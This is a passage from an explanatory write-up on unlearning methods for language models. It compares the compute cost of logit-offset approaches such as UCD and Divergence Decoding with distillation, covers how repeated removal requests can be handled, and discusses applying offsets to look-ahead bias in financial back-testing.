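UCD is much easier to train because only the small models need training. The main text describes all the earlier methods as infeasible at this size on eight H200s, but the appendix lists gradient ascent as trainable on the same hardware.

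The comparison reverses when the system is running, because a fine-tuned model needs one H200 and UCD needs four. Training happens once, but the developer pays for the running hardware for as long as the service operates. UCD may not need all four H200s, though, since the weights of its three models take up 192 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and would fit on two with room to spare. A large service could also share the auxiliary models among several target models.

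### When is distillation cheaper?

Distillation trains the correction into a copy of the target, so the developer pays for one round of training and then runs a single model. Merchant and Levy calculate how much text the system must process before distillation becomes cheaper than running the offset.

Both options require trained auxiliaries, so that cost cancels out. The offset then needs 4n extra operations per token, or 4n × I for I tokens. Distillation needs

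(6N + 4n) × e × d

operations, where d is the number of tokens in the forget set and e is the number of training epochs. The 6N is the usual estimate for training a model with N parameters on one token, and the 4n is for running the auxiliaries on it. The two costs are equal when

I = 3N × e × d ÷ (2n) + e × d

For an 8-billion-parameter target, one-billion-parameter auxiliaries, ten epochs and a forget set of one million tokens (slightly more than in MUSE's News task), the first term is 120 million and the second is 10 million, so distillation takes less total compute after 130 million tokens. At 500 tokens per answer, that is 260,000 answers, which a popular chatbot would reach quickly and a small research project might never reach. Users' prompts also count toward the 130 million tokens, because the auxiliaries have to process them too.

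The formula leaves out the frozen copy of the target in the distillation teacher, which needs another 2N operations per token. If the developer runs this copy again in every epoch, the break-even point rises to 170 million tokens. If the developer stores the teacher's logits after one pass, the break-even point is about 125 million, so the omission doesn't change the overall conclusion.

The sizes of the models and the forget set matter more. With a 70-billion-parameter target and one-billion-parameter auxiliaries, the break-even point is about 1.06 billion tokens. With the 8-billion-parameter target and a forget set of one 1,000-token article, it is only 130,000 tokens, or 260 answers. By this measure, a developer with one short removal request should distil almost immediately.

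But the formula assumes that the first training run succeeds. Merchant and Levy tried many combinations of temperature and learning rate, and twenty trial runs would raise the break-even point about twentyfold. Distillation also slightly lowered the scores on TOFU, and a developer might not accept that loss to save some computation.

### What happens when more removal requests arrive?

Keeping a separate δ-Unlearning copy for each request suits a company whose customers want different things removed, but a public chatbot has to apply every removal to every answer. The developer could add together the offsets from all the small models, but each request would then require running another model. For ten requests, with an 8-billion-parameter target and 1-billion-parameter small models, the ten trained copies and the frozen copy they share would add 138% to the computation. Huang and colleagues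 didn't test whether several offsets still work when added together.

The developer could instead train one pair of auxiliaries to cover all the requests, which keeps the extra computation at 2n ÷ N. With UCD or Divergence Decoding, the developer would add each new text to the forget set and retrain the contaminated auxiliary on the whole set. Training it only on the new text would be quicker, but a model can lose what it learned earlier when it trains on something else. If the contaminated auxiliary lost the text from the first request, the offset would stop suppressing that text and the target could reveal it again.

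Trigram models avoid this problem because the developer can count the word sequences in a new text and add the results to the existing counts, which leaves the earlier counts intact.

The offset did about as well as most fine-tuning methods in MUSE's test of successive requests. Merchant and Levy also distilled those requests into the target one after another, and the result was within the same margin of error. However, the test has only four requests, and a large service could receive thousands.

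### Testing financial forecasts

Back-testing means running a trading strategy on past data to see how well it would have done. A language model trained in 2024 was trained on text about the 2008 financial crisis, so if it makes trading decisions for 2007, it can use information that no investor had at the time. This look-ahead bias can make a strategy look better than it would have been. Training a separate large model for every historical date would avoid the bias but cost far too much.

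To use an offset, the tester could train the contaminated auxiliary on text from after the chosen date and the clean one on text from before it. Merchant and Levy recommend running the offset directly for such tests because the volume is low. A back-test with 10,000 decisions of 1,000 tokens each would process 10 million tokens, far below the break-even point of 130 million in the earlier example. A larger forget set would raise the break-even point.

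The tester would need full logits, which in practice means using an open-weight model. The strength, α, also has to be right, as in the bank's test. To set it, the tester could use published forecasts from before the crisis, choosing the α that best reproduces the forecasters' odds for some events and then checking it on others.

Merchant and Levy don't report a back-test in the Divergence Decoding paper, and the task is harder than the benchmarks in at least one way. TOFU and MUSE mostly test facts stated in the forget set, but the crisis also changed how people wrote about banks, mortgages and risk in general. A small auxiliary might learn that Lehman Brothers failed without learning more generally that mortgage lending was riskier than it looked. The offset would then hide the bankruptcy, but the target could still avoid bank shares in 2007.
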